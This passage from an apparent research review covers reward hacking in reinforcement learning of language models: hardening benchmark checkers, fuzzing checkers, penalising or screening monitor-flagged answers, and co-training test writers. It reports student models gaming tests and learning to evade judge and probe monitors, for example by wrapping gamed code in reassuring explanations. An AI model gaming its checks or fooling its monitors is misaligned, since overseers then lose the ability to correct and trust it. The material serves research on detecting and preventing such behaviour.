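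This method needs a reference solution and a supervisor that can solve the task, and a weak supervisor may lack either. The researchers excluded tasks that the weaker model could not complete in an initial check, and the last safeguard requires a fresh solution. The results therefore cover students that are better at cheating than their supervisor, but not students that can solve tasks their supervisor can't. On those tasks, a supervisor could not easily tell a repair that stops cheating from one that rejects all honest work.

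Measuring success also required a strong judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, to decide which attacks counted as cheating. The honest pass rates come from the checkers alone, so they may include mistakes that the checkers miss.

Repairing a checker can also make it reject honest solutions, as an earlier study by some of the same researchers shows. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used Gemini 3 Flash to repair KernelBench's checker and tested each change on only one reference solution. Successful cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to zero, but the pass rate for honest solutions also fell to zero, because the repairs had blocked a standard programming tool that the reference solution did not use. After the researchers showed Gemini 3 Flash some of the honest solutions that had failed, it relaxed the restrictions. The pass rate recovered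 to 98%, and cheating stayed at zero.

On Terminal Bench, the same study had a model solve the tasks from scratch after each repair. Cheating fell from 39% to 17%, but honest passes still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. Some checkers could not be repaired. For example, one task required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, and the checker could not detect whether the agent had done so.

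### Fuzzing a checker before training

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used it on checkers for arithmetic answers, tool commands and short programs. A script generates variants of an answer, most of them wrong, and runs each through a loose checker and a stricter one. A variant that only the loose checker accepts points to a possible fault.

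The loose checkers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong commands and 56% of wrong programs. Ray deliberately planted the checkers' faults, so these rates are weak evidence about checkers in use. The method was better at showing which repairs mattered. For programs, checking the returned value instead of the printed text cut false accepts from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest.

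Ray also tested three existing checkers. One for mathematics, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct number appeared in the text but the student had not marked it as the final answer, and some developers might consider it acceptable to pass such answers. A stricter mathematics checker accepted none of the 60, but it failed to read 24 of all 100 answers, compared with 10 for math-verify. A checker for commands accepted none of 80 wrong commands, but only because it could not read any of them, so its false-accept rate of zero is not evidence that it can detect wrong commands.

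Ray used two simple search procedures to look for high-scoring answers in a fixed set, rather than training a language model. With the loose arithmetic checker, the average reward reached about 0.97, but the stricter checker accepted only 15 to 17% of the answers.

Fuzzing needs a stricter checker and program variants that the supervisor knows are wrong. A supervisor with a stricter checker could train the model with it, unless it was too slow or expensive. Someone also has to think of the variants, and a person who left [4, 7, 4] out of the tests for duplicates might not think of a program that fails on that input.

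### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

A supervisor can also leave the checker as it is and add a monitor that flags suspicious answers during training. The supervisor can either reduce the reward for flagged answers or exclude them from the update, which is called screening. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two methods on programming problems with a known loophole, using Qwen3-4B as the student and ten runs per set-up. Without a monitor, the student ended up gaming the tests in all ten runs.

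One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the student's internal activations, and the other was a judge model, Qwen3 235B, that reads the student's answers. Most runs still ended in gaming when a monitor's flag led to a penalty. Students trained with the judge solved only slightly more problems than before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as the real ones or better, even when they were less accurate. Random errors were also the less harmful kind in the arithmetic experiments.

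The reward values show why accuracy still matters. A program that passes earns 3, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flag subtracts 3. If the monitor is wrong 10% of the time at random, cheating earns:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average if the student solves 35% of problems. This includes the penalties that the monitor wrongly gives to honest attempts. With the same rewards, honest work pays better than cheating only when:

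solve rate > 2 × monitor's error rate

Solving problems honestly is better for the student than cheating only if it can solve more than 20% of them when the monitor is wrong 10% of the time, or more than 60% when the monitor is wrong 30% of the time. On very hard problems, cheating may therefore remain the better option even with a fairly accurate monitor.

Adding easier problems reduced gaming even without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues added enough of them to raise the initial solve rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in gaming fell from 100% to 60%.

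Students also learned to evade the monitors. Those trained against the judge surrounded gamed code with reassuring explanations. The share of gamed answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, although this feature alone was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%, so replacing the judge with a new one may not help much.

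At first, students trained against the probe produced gamed answers that the probe already misjudged. Later, their internal activations changed so that the probe became less accurate. Screening prevented that change, presumably because discarded answers give the student no penalty to avoid, but students could still exploit the probe's original mistakes. Screening did not help when the judge was used instead. Heavier penalties suppressed more gaming, but under the harshest setting, students in 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers.

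A monitor can also change the advantage instead of subtracting a fixed amount from the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that this substantially reduced gaming and restored programming performance in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Wong and colleagues then tested two combinations of methods. Both used easier problems and more sensitive monitors, but one added a more capable judge and the other added screening with a probe. In a medical chat task, both combinations reduced agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses to the level of a student trained without the loophole. In a biography task, the combination with the judge cut the rate of invented facts by 86 points, but the one with the probe cut it by only 9. The researchers conclude that no method fully removed gaming without some loss of performance. However, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*,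 an earlier study with the same student model, reported that its best methods matched training without a loophole.

These monitors depended on resources that a weak supervisor may not have. The main judge had almost 60 times as many parameters as the student, and more capable judges did better still. Four judges were about equally accurate before training, but students trained with GLM 5.1 later solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

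A probe trained on examples of this loophole also worked well, but the examples came from three runs in which the researchers had let the student game the tests. A supervisor facing an unknown loophole would have no such examples. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the probe, the student neither gamed the tests nor evaded the probe. In new runs, the probe still suppressed gaming, but the student's activations shifted as much as they had with the original probe.

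### Training the checker and the student together

If a fixed checker falls behind, another option is to train it alongside the student. Prover–verifier games, applied to language models in 2024, are an early example. As Zhong and colleagues note, a model that wrote solutions and a model that checked them trained together to make the solutions easier to follow. The writer also practised producing convincing wrong solutions, which gave the checker harder errors to learn from. Known answers showed which solutions were wrong.

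Developers could also keep retraining a step grader on the student's latest work, but this requires reliable labels for the student's newest errors, and careless retraining can make a checker worse. DeepSeek considered retraining too burdensome. Limiting the grader's influence takes less work, for example by using the lowest step score instead of the sum. *VeriGate* (2026) uses step scores only when the answer check gives no learning signal, such as when every attempt in a group fails. When the step grader was the only reward, the scores it gave rose quickly while the number of correct answers barely changed. With *VeriGate*, scores and correct answers stayed much more closely aligned. This method requires an answer key, and the step grader is still the only guide on problems that the student never solves.

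For programming, researchers have trained models to write the tests. *Code-A1* (2026) rewards one model for writing programs that pass and another for writing valid tests that expose faults. Using separate models prevents a model from writing easy tests for its own programs. After training, a test writer with 3 billion parameters scored 15.29 on a combined measure of test quality, slightly above the 14.72 scored by a 7-billion-parameter model without this training.

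A test writer also needs a reason not to write tests that everything fails or everything passes. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced a method called CURE, whose reward for a test works out as follows:

reward = share of correct programs that pass − share of wrong programs that pass

This is the same quantity as *J*, the threshold for learning from a checker with random errors. It is 0 for a test that every program passes and reaches its maximum of 1 for a test that passes only the correct ones.

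Calculating this reward requires knowing which programs are correct. *RM-RF* (2026) describes CURE as working without ground-truth code, but CURE still needs ground-truth tests, because it counts a program as correct only if it passes all of them. *ATGen* (2025) similarly needs a trusted test suite, because it trains its test writer on programs that pass the writer's current tests but fail that suite.

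If the trusted suite is weak, CURE can penalise a correct test. For example, the program that compares neighbours passes all three tests for the duplicates task, so CURE would count it as correct. That program would fail a new test on [4, 7, 4], and the test writer would lose reward for finding an error that the original tests missed.
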